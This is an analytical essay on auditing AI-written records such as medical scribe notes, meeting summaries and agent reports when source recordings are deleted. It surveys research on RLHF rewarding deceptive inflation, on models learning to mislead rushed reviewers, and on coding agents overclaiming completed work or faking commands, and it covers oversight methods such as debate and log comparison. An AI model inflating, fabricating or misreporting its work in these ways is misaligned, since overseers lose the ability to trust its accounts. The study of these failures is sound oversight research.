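Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California the first state to require disclosure. But when EFF urged lawmakers to pass the California bill, it described Utah as already passing laws on AI report-writing tools. Its account of the Utah proposal mentions disclosure but not keeping drafts. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any narrative written with AI.

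California police may therefore become the first large group of reviewers whose catch rate researchers could measure in everyday work. Researchers would have to obtain the footage, the first draft and the signed report, and compare them. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, so in agencies that keep this setting, the comparison would cover mostly minor incidents.

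### Meeting assistants

The organiser or employer usually decides what to save from a meeting, and there is no equivalent of an evidence room. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant combines AI with a meeting's transcript and recording. But Copilot can also run only during a Teams meeting, using a temporary transcript that the software doesn't save. If a participant copies that Copilot summary into the minutes, the other participants can check it only against memory once the call ends.

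Legal pressure favours not keeping the recording. Ruehr, in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, discusses claims that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants' knowledge. She advises companies to assess such tools as devices that capture communications and therefore carry privacy and wiretap risks. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that plaintiffs are still bringing such cases, including against assistants built into other products. A company that saves nothing has less to hand over in a lawsuit, but it can't show what people decided in a disputed meeting.

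### Whether European law requires retention

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. These logs record how a system operated, such as when it ran or failed. An AI scribe's logs could meet the requirement without containing the conversation, and a scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

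The Act's heavier duties are more likely to apply to software that checks doctors. Misrai and colleagues explain that the Act treats systems for evaluating workers as high-risk, which would probably include a hospital's tool for auditing clinicians from transcripts. A hospital could thus face more regulation for using transcripts to find mistakes than for using them to write notes. European data-protection law adds pressure to delete recordings of consultations because it gives special protection to the health information they contain. Misrai and colleagues conclude that neither law forbids audits with proper safeguards, but neither gives a medical reason to keep the recording.

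### Compromises between keeping and deleting

Most practical proposals keep some recordings for some time, but they differ in whom they help. The table uses the example of the woman with high blood pressure, who objects to her note when she returns after a month.

| Rule | Doctor checking the draft | Patient objecting after a month | Researcher measuring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete after 14 days | Yes, if the product allows playback | No | Only within the 14 days |
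| Delete after sign-off | Yes, until she signs | No | No |
| Pause deletion when someone objects | No extra help | Only if the recording still exists | Disputed notes only |
| Keep a random sample | No extra help | Only if her visit is in the sample | Yes |
| Keep transcripts without names | No extra help | No | Yes, if the matching draft and note are kept too |

Deleting the recording once the doctor has verified the note is a sensible rule if she checks carefully. But it rewards speed, because the sooner she signs, the sooner the evidence is deleted. It also ends the review before the patient has taken part. The rule would work better if the recording were kept until the patient had been able to read the note and object.

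A hold on disputed recordings intrudes little on privacy, since it affects few patients and is usually placed at their own request. NHS England already expects AI scribes to support such holds. But a hold can't bring back a deleted file, so its usefulness depends on how long recordings are normally kept. Disputed notes are also a poor guide to the accuracy of ordinary ones, because patients can object only to errors they notice.

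A random sample solves that problem but helps few individuals. Misrai and colleagues would select visits at random, with more from high-risk care, and add any that involved certain serious events. They would keep the audio only until the clinician had validated the transcript, or for a brief period of quality checks, and then work from transcripts with the names replaced. Without the audio, an auditor could not tell whether the patient said "fifteen" or "fifty", so somebody has to check the transcripts against it before it is deleted.

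Goodman and Morgan's proposals address hospitals' fear of lawsuits. Transcripts that nobody can link to a patient would carry much less legal risk, and American law may already shield those that a hospital uses strictly to improve quality. For transcripts that still identify people, they suggest new laws that would keep them out of malpractice cases, at least for a time. Researchers would gain a great deal from such laws, but an injured patient might not, because the hospital could then hold proof of the error that she wasn't allowed to use.

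A clinic could combine these rules by keeping every recording for 60 days after the patient receives the note, letting the doctor and patient open it, extending the period for any dispute, and setting aside a small random sample before deleting the rest. The woman with the wrong dose would then return a month before her recording was due to be deleted. But the clinic would hold sensitive audio from every visit for two months, and some patients would reasonably refuse. None of the organisations here has published a comparison of such rules, so the right number of days is still a guess.

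## What a model learns from reviewers who cannot see the event

A clinic can delete a recording and still keep the doctor's corrections, which a developer may use to train the next version of the scribe. The developer then treats approval as evidence that a draft was good. But a doctor who works from memory also approves drafts with errors when she doesn't remember the visit well enough to notice them, and training on her decisions can make those errors more common.

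The usual way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early failure of this method from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging the hand from a video sometimes thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

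### True return and observed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does when reviewers see only part of what happened, a condition called partial observability. Their model has four parts:

- The state sequence s is everything that happens during the task. The AI system sees all of it.
- The observation O(s) is the part the reviewer sees. Different sequences can produce the same observation.
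- The belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the reviewer, after seeing O(s), assigns to each sequence s′ that might have occurred.
- The return G(s) measures how good the sequence really is by the reviewer's own values.

The reviewer can't judge G(s) directly, so she judges an average over everything she thinks might have happened. This is the observed return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all s′.

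Lang and colleagues assume that the reviewer usually picks the option with the higher observed return, G_obs, and more reliably when the difference is large. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training then maximises the average observed return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J.

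ChatGPT users are in this position when they rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A reviewer can overrate what the AI system did or underrate it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overrates it and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A system can therefore raise its observed return by doing better work, by making the reviewer overrate it more, or by making her underrate it less. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with a reference policy:

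- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J than the reference.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. A scribe that adds a normal lung examination because reviewers like complete notes would fit the first. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second with a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step. A scribe could similarly fill the note with quotations to reassure a suspicious doctor, who then has to read them all.

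Their main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur if the state sequence completely determines the observation, the trained policy is the best by J_obs but not by J, and the reference policy is the best by J but not by J_obs.

This follows from the equation above. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the reference but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. If the behaviour that looks best to the reviewer is actually best, the theorem doesn't apply and neither problem need occur.

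### Experiments with a hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an AI assistant that installs software while a reviewer reads the log. In the first example, the assistant earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver, then tries to install a package called CUDA. It earns 10 points if this succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and it loses a further r points if it hides a failure this way.

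If CUDA does not appear in the log, the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried to use it. A reviewer who gives probability p to a hidden failure values this log at 1 − p(5 + r), and she values a log with a visible failure at −4. The assistant therefore benefits from hiding failures whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, for example, it benefits whenever the reviewer thinks a hidden failure is less likely than not.

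In the second example, the assistant installs Python and then a package called NumPy, whose installation produces no message when it succeeds. If the reviewer is too suspicious of silence, training favours a long log that she would rather not read, which is overjustification. Training favours skipping NumPy altogether if she is too trusting, because skipping the installation also produces no message.

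The researchers then tested both examples with a simulated reviewer, a reward model fitted to the reviewer's choices and a policy that maximised the learned reward. In the first example, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, it did so in all but four of the settings they tried. The simulated reviewer followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so these experiments check the calculations but don't show how often real training goes wrong.

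A log with no entry for an event is like a clinical note with no mention of a symptom. When a note doesn't mention dizziness, the doctor has to decide whether the patient never raised it or the scribe left it out. If she usually assumes the patient never raised it, training on her reviews favours a scribe that drops anything it couldn't make out over one that marks the gap.

### A scribe that missed a fact

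Suppose the mother and daughter in the blood-pressure visit talk at once and the scribe can't make out the dose. It can flag the gap, which is worth 0, or fill in a dose, which is worth 1 if correct and −2 if wrong. These values and the probabilities below are only illustrations.

If the doctor remembers the dose, she values a false completion at −2. If she has forgotten it, she has to judge by how far she trusts the scribe. Suppose she gives a completion a 90% chance of being right. She then values it at

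0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7,

even when it is false. If m is the probability that she remembers, the average value she gives to a false completion is

0.7(1 − m) − 2m = 0.7 − 2.7m.

The false dose scores above 0, the value of an honest gap, whenever m is below about 0.26. A scribe trained on such scores would learn to invent a dose. At m = 0.2, for example, the false dose scores 0.16 although its true value is −2, which is deceptive inflation.

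The threshold depends heavily on how much the doctor trusts the scribe. If she thinks completions are only 80% likely to be right, the scribe gains from inventing only when m is below 0.17. If she thinks they are less than two-thirds likely to be right, the scribe never gains from it. A scribe with a good record therefore has more to gain from inventing.

In practice, some guesses are right, which makes the problem worse. If half of the completions are correct, filling the gap has a true average value of −0.5, but the doctor's average score becomes 0.7 − 1.2m, which rewards guessing whenever m is below about 0.58.

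m is the chance that a doctor who reads one particular false dose remembers the true one well enough to reject it. It depends on recognition as well as recall, and on how much the fact mattered to her. Recall rates from conversation experiments are not a valid substitute for m, because they cover every idea in a chat and measure recall without a prompt. Nobody has measured m for doctors reviewing a scribe's drafts.

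### Where the theory fits poorly

Lang and colleagues assume that what the reviewer sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the AI system says. They mention but don't analyze the harder case of a system that manages someone's assets and reports gains that don't exist. An AI-written account is a case of this kind, because the system's text is what the reviewer observes. One could extend the model by counting the text as part of the state, but a system that writes the account would still have more control over what the reviewer sees than the installation assistant, which could suppress a message but couldn't write a false one.

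They also assume that the reviewer's internal state does not change, but reading a draft can change what she remembers. Suppose 35% of doctors would have named the right dose before reading the draft, but only 20% still reject the false one afterwards. With the values above, the average score for the false dose rises from about −0.25 to 0.16. Training could then favour wording that weakens the reviewer's memory, such as a precise figure stated confidently. This is a prediction from the model, and none of the RLHF experiments described here measured reviewers' memories.

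Another difficulty is that the theorem requires the state to determine the observation, but whether a doctor remembers a dose is partly luck. This matters when reviewers choose between drafts instead of scoring them. Suppose reviewers who remember the dose always prefer the draft that leaves a gap, and those who have forgotten always prefer the one that fills in a false dose. The false dose then wins most comparisons whenever m is below 0.5, whereas with scoring the threshold is 0.26. The way a developer collects judgements can therefore change how much invention the same reviewers reward.

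Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values or hold beliefs about every detail of what happened. They consider their assumption about how reviewers choose optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Modelling what the reviewer believes

If the developer knows what reviewers believe when they see an account, it can correct for those beliefs. In the example with m = 0.2, false doses receive an average score of 0.16. Let x be their true value to the doctor. A developer who knows m, the doctor's level of trust and the value of a correct dose can write

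0.16 = 0.2x + 0.8(0.9 + 0.1x),

and solve for x, which gives −2. The developer doesn't need to know m exactly. One who wrongly thought it was 0.4 would get about −0.83, which would still discourage invention. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this, that small errors about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but only if her feedback would be enough to settle the return once her beliefs were known.

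Reviewers' feedback is sometimes not enough to determine the return function. If doctors never remember the dose and fully trust every completion, they score a false dose at 1 whatever x is, so x can't be inferred from their scores. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the set of changes to the return function that would leave all the reviewer's judgements the same. There is no ambiguity in the NumPy example, but in the CUDA example a successful installation looks the same with and without suppressed messages, so feedback determines only an average value for the two.

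The researchers tested the correction in four versions of these examples, all of which ordinary RLHF had got wrong. Training that accounted for the reviewer's beliefs found the best policy in three, though in one of those, ambiguity remained and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case in which a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

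Nobody can list a doctor's beliefs about every possible version of a visit, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the dose is right or an examination took place. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the reviewers' beliefs, across everything they see, cover the combinations of features that can occur. This requires reviewers to notice every kind of flaw at least sometimes. They can miss most invented lung examinations, but if they miss all of them, a model can't learn from their feedback that such inventions are bad.

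Lang and Forré also suggest a practical method, which they haven't tested. The developer would train the reward model only on what the reviewer saw, then apply it to the full record of what happened. For a scribe, that could mean training on doctors' scores of the notes alone, then scoring new notes together with their transcripts. The method works best when the reward model is trained on the same information the reviewer had. A doctor who attended the visit also has her memory of it, which can't be included in the training data.

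In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that somebody has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't feasible for open-ended text. They instead train a second model, a monitor, to read everything the first model did and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the first model loses reward when the verifier confirms one. They prove that this leads to honest behaviour if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalty outweighs the gain from deceiving.

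In tests with small models on role-playing, web search and online shopping, this method reduced deception in the role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative. But the monitor needs the complete record, so a scribe developer could use the method only on visits whose recording or transcript still exists.

### Reviewers with too little time

The best-known experiment with human reviewers gave them the source but little time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, then asked people to judge the output from before and after training. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

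| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but reviewers approved them more often. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that passed reviewers' simple tests but failed harder ones. Reviewers spent as much time as before or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Models trained on the correct answers misled reviewers far less often.

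In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the question-answering part. The reward models had scored each answer without seeing the passage. The model that wrote the answers had seen only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Since it could hardly learn to answer correctly, it learned to write answers that sounded right. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

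When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

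The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to reviewers who lack the source. A reward model that can't see the passage is much like a reviewer who can't open the recording, since both have to judge whether an answer sounds right. But when Chandna and colleagues withheld the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. Hiding the source prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but didn't always make it less accurate.

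### Training on clinicians' edits

Scribe developers can also get feedback from the changes doctors make before signing, but there is little public evidence about how they use it. In *How AI Scribes Learn from Physician Edits*, Dave says that the vendor S10.AI uses RLHF to learn from edits, but this is the company's own marketing and gives no results. Daniel Yang, who oversees AI at the health system Kaiser Permanente, told KFF Health News that Kaiser's scribe learns from regular visits as it goes. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Taps Abridge to Train AI on Real Doctor Visits* reports that Abridge trains on visits with patients' identifiers removed. Neither report establishes that the training used doctors' corrections.

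The best evidence on what such training would do comes from *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Abridge and two universities. They examined edits to the assessment and plan section of 30,000 real notes drafted by an AI scribe, and estimated that in more than 45% of the notes the doctor had made at least one clinical change that the model's input didn't support.

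A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one researcher then checked 20 cases and agreed with 80% of them, which gives an estimate of 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). With so few checks, the true figure could easily be a third or a half.

An edit can be correct even if the transcript doesn't support it. A doctor who listened to the patient's chest in silence is right to add "lungs clear" to the note. But if a developer trains the scribe to reproduce the edited note from the transcript, the scribe learns to write "lungs clear" when nobody has mentioned the lungs, including after visits where the doctor may not have examined them. Unlike in the example of the invented dose, the scribe can learn to fabricate here without any reviewer making a mistake.

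Jeong and colleagues tested this with hospital discharge summaries, because real edits aren't public. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays from the patients' earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's actual summary. The researchers trained the models to imitate the edited versions, a simpler method than RLHF.

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' own, but less faithful to the notes. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another's from 2.92 to 1.95 and the third's from 2.32 to 2.14. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and, for eight of them, judged the version from the model without this training to be better supported.

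The researchers then used a language model to find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. The summaries still became more like the clinicians' and stayed about as faithful to the notes as before. For nine of the ten patients, the nurse practitioners rated them at least as well supported as the untrained model's. For drafts from one of the three models, this filter agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether an edit was supported, so it must have missed some unsupported edits and undone some supported ones.

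This filter compares each edit with the source the model worked from, so a developer that has kept only drafts and signed notes can't use it. The filter also checks only the changes that doctors made. If a draft leaves out the patient's dizziness and the doctor doesn't notice, the signed note lacks it too, and training on that note teaches the scribe that leaving it out was correct.

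## Oversight methods for events the reviewer cannot see

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for ways to supervise AI work that people can't fully check themselves. Some of these methods suit a reviewer who has less information about an event than the AI system, such as a doctor who has half forgotten a visit or a supervisor who never attended it. Nearly all of them require a surviving record of the event, even if the reviewer never opens it.

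| Method | What the reviewer sees | What stays hidden | Does a source have to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments and checked quotations | The rest of the text | Yes, for the debaters and the quotation check |
| Summaries of summaries | One step of the summary and the text it came from | Everything below that step | Yes, until someone has judged the lowest step |
| Eliciting unreported knowledge | The model's answers or its internal state | The event | Yes, or the model's state from that time |
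| Independent accounts | Several accounts | The event | Only until the accounts exist |
| Comparing reports with logs | The report and the log | Whatever the log doesn't record | Yes, the log |
| Random audit | The sources of a few events | All the other events | Yes, for the sample |

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

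Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Human judges received a question about a story and two possible answers, but only the debaters could read the story. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

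Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy, partly because GPT-4 offered few useful quotations and argued badly for wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. They also measured how well judges did without help.

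| Judges and debaters | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| People judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judging AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether her draft is right is like a judge with one consultant, so a more articulate chatbot could make her review worse.

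Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison with AI judges and more kinds of text. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did best when they could read the article itself. The AI judges that Khan and colleagues tested likewise scored 92.5% when they could read the story and 76% after a debate. Debate is therefore a second choice, for cases where the reviewer lacks the time or permission to read the source.

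### What the quotations do

Khan and colleagues used software to mark quotations that exactly matched the text, and told judges to trust only those. In a test of what the quotations contributed, AI judges did worst when the debaters could only argue and best when the debaters could only quote. Free argument apparently helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer.

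Suppose two models have the transcript of the blood-pressure visit and argue about the dose. The first quotes the patient saying 5 mg. The second quotes the daughter's correction and the patient's agreement. Both quotations are genuine, but the second settles the question. A link from the note to the transcript might have led the reviewer only to the first. But a quotation checked against the transcript, like a link to it, still includes any speech recognition errors in that passage.

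The judge also sees very little of the conversation. In the debates Michael and colleagues ran between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, which would be about 70 words of a 2,000-word transcript. A hospital could let an outside reviewer settle the dispute over the dose without revealing the patient's comments about her family.

None of this works once the transcript is gone, because the models have nothing to quote and the software has nothing to check a quotation against. Khan and colleagues warn that a debater could then invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Two models arguing from the note alone could discuss only whether 5 mg is a plausible dose, and 10 mg is just as plausible. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes debates about public claims in which debaters attach a web link to each piece of evidence, but a private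 conversation has no published sources to link to.

### Debates with nothing hidden

More recent studies have mostly used judges who can see everything the debaters see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence in the hidden text, rather than from judges evaluating arguments better. They gave AI judges programming problems and logic puzzles, each with a proposed answer, and added a critic who could agree or disagree with that answer.

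The critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. This suggests a clinic could use a shorter version of debate, in which one model reads the transcript and lists its objections to the note, each with a quotation. The model could also point out an omission by quoting what the patient said about dizziness.

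Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no special access to the answers. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no clear difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

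These debaters could at least draw on what they had learned about the subject in training. No model has learned in training what one patient said to her doctor last month, so debate should work less well for a visit with no surviving source.

Debate can also supply the reward when developers train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to limit the critic's word count, because in early runs it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Clinical notes would be harder to judge, because a mathematical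 solution contains most of what a judge needs to check it, but a note doesn't contain the conversation it describes.

### Summaries of summaries

A long source raises a different problem, since a reviewer may be allowed to read all of it but not have time. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarise short sections of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, and repeat this until it had a summary of the whole book. People judged each step against the text that went into it, so someone judging the last step had to read only a few summaries instead of the book.

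The same approach could work for a two-day meeting or a long hospital stay, but nobody at a higher step can see a mistake made lower down. If the summary of one ward round says that a drain should stay in when the surgeon wanted it out, a discharge summary that repeats the mistake will still match its input. Omissions also accumulate. If each step has a 90% chance of keeping an important fact, three steps together have a 73% chance of keeping it (0.9³).

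This method divides a source into readable pieces, but it doesn't replace a missing source, because the lowest-level summaries have to be checked against the original. The same problem already occurs in medicine when software summarises a patient's old notes. Each note is itself a lowest-level summary, which a doctor may have approved from memory. A reviewer who compares the new summary with the notes can find errors the software introduced, but not a dose that a note wrongly records as 5 mg instead of 10 mg.

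### What the model knows but does not report

A scribe may have left information out of the note. For example, when the mother and daughter talked at once, the scribe may have rated "five" and "ten" almost equally likely and then written "5 mg" without mentioning the doubt. The simplest remedy is to ask the scribe what it left out or was unsure of. The answer may not be honest or complete, especially if training rewarded the scribe for confident notes.

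*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test other remedies. The researchers trained models to conceal something, such as a secret word or the user's gender, when asked directly. They then tried to extract the secret, in some cases by examining the model's internal activity. Because they had planted the secret, they could tell whether a method had worked. With a real scribe, they would need the recording to check whether the extracted information was true.

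The doctor also has to ask these questions while the transcript still exists. A language model doesn't ordinarily retain a visit after processing it, because writing a note doesn't change the model's permanent parameters. If she asks about the dose a month later and the transcript has gone, the model can only read the note, as she can, and guess. A scribe could save its answers beside the note, for example "dose unclear, 5 or 10 mg" or "dizziness mentioned, not included". This list would outlast the recording and remind a doctor who had forgotten both points. None of these experiments tested whether a scribe's list would be accurate.

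### Several accounts of one event

If the microphone cut out while the daughter was correcting the dose, every model that works from the recording will find 5 mg and nothing to contradict it. Running more models helps with mistakes that each makes separately, but not with a fault in the recording they share.

Let c be the chance that the recording misleads every model in the same way, and let M be the chance that most of the models are wrong for reasons of their own. If a reviewer accepts the majority's answer, it is wrong with probability

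c + (1 − c)M.

Suppose all the models make the same mistake in 3% of cases (c = 3%), and each model independently makes a mistake in 10% of the remaining cases. A single model is then wrong 12.7% of the time, a majority vote of three models 5.7%, and a majority vote of nine 3.1%. Adding more models cannot bring the error rate below 3%.

A better model doesn't help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three AI judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so access to the source mattered far more than the choice of judge. These judges lacked the whole source,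 while models that share a damaged recording lack only part of it. Still, no model can reliably recover what its input leaves out.

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, also found in one test that judges caught 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with the full text. A clinic worried about privacy might therefore keep only the seconds of audio that support each dose and allergy in the note. Those clips would settle a dispute about the amlodipine, but not one about the dizziness missing from the note.

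When models disagree, a reviewer knows which parts of an account to check, but she learns less when they agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI advisers try to settle their differences before a judge decides. The method assumes that the judge will nearly always accept an answer the advisers agree on. In the example, both advisers would agree on 5 mg and the judge would accept it.

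The memories of people who were in the room don't depend on the microphone. The daughter may remember saying 10 mg, and her account is a separate source if she gives it before reading the note. If she and the doctor both read "5 mg" first, their agreement may come from the note.

The way a group combines its judgements also affects its accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, while adding more AI judges gave no significant improvement. When similar judges discussed a question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Someone who circulates meeting notes might therefore do better to collect each participant's corrections privately before anyone discusses them.

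### AI agents' reports and their logs

AI agents carry out tasks that take many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. The user often reads only the agent's final report, which is an account of events that nobody watched. Unlike most medical visits, this work usually leaves a lasting record, because the software running the agent logs each command and its result. Three studies from late 2026 compared agents' reports with these logs.

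Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.2% contained at least one claim that contradicted or went beyond the records. In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged the agent, most false claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent announced that a corrected program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version. As with the thumb splint that became a wrist brace, the false statement was based on real events.

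Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured omissions in 5,115 sessions. The average report mentioned only 9.4% of the logged actions. Leaving out most actions is not a fault in itself, since a typical session had 59 and readers don't want a list of them all. It is more worrying that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work. AI scribes make a similar mistake when they record a test as done although the doctor only proposed it.

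A log doesn't guarantee a good check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked an AI model whether the logs supported the agents' claims, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of these claims and they accepted only 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. In one session, an agent had written "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files.

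Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, chose a task that was easier to check. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files each had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one line. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. When reporting on these incomplete reviews, agents claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of cases and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, so over half of all the reports were misleading.

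Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A user with only the report couldn't have told the two groups apart. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, as the theory of RLHF under partial observability would predict, but they didn't test this.

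Software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when given only a simple prompt to look for such claims. The detector isn't designed to find omissions, such as an unread file that the report never mentions.

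The agent must also be unable to change the log, because a reviewer can't check an account against a source that the same agent could rewrite. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked commands.

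### Random audits

If a hospital can't keep every recording, it can keep a few and check those notes thoroughly. Let k be the share of sources it keeps and s the share of errors that an auditor finds with the source. The audit then finds any given error with probability ks. If errors occur independently in n different visits, it finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − ks)ⁿ.

Suppose a hospital keeps 5% of its recordings and auditors find 90% of the errors in the AI-written accounts of those visits. The chance that they find any given error is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%.

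| Errors, each in a different visit | Chance of finding at least one | Average number left unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 37% | 9.6 |
| 50 | 90% | 47.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 95.5 |

The audit will almost certainly reveal that a scribe makes a common kind of mistake, but it will leave nearly all the faulty records uncorrected. There is a 4.5% chance that it will correct the note of the woman with the wrong dose. She benefits mainly if the hospital learns from other patients' notes and fixes the software before her next visit.

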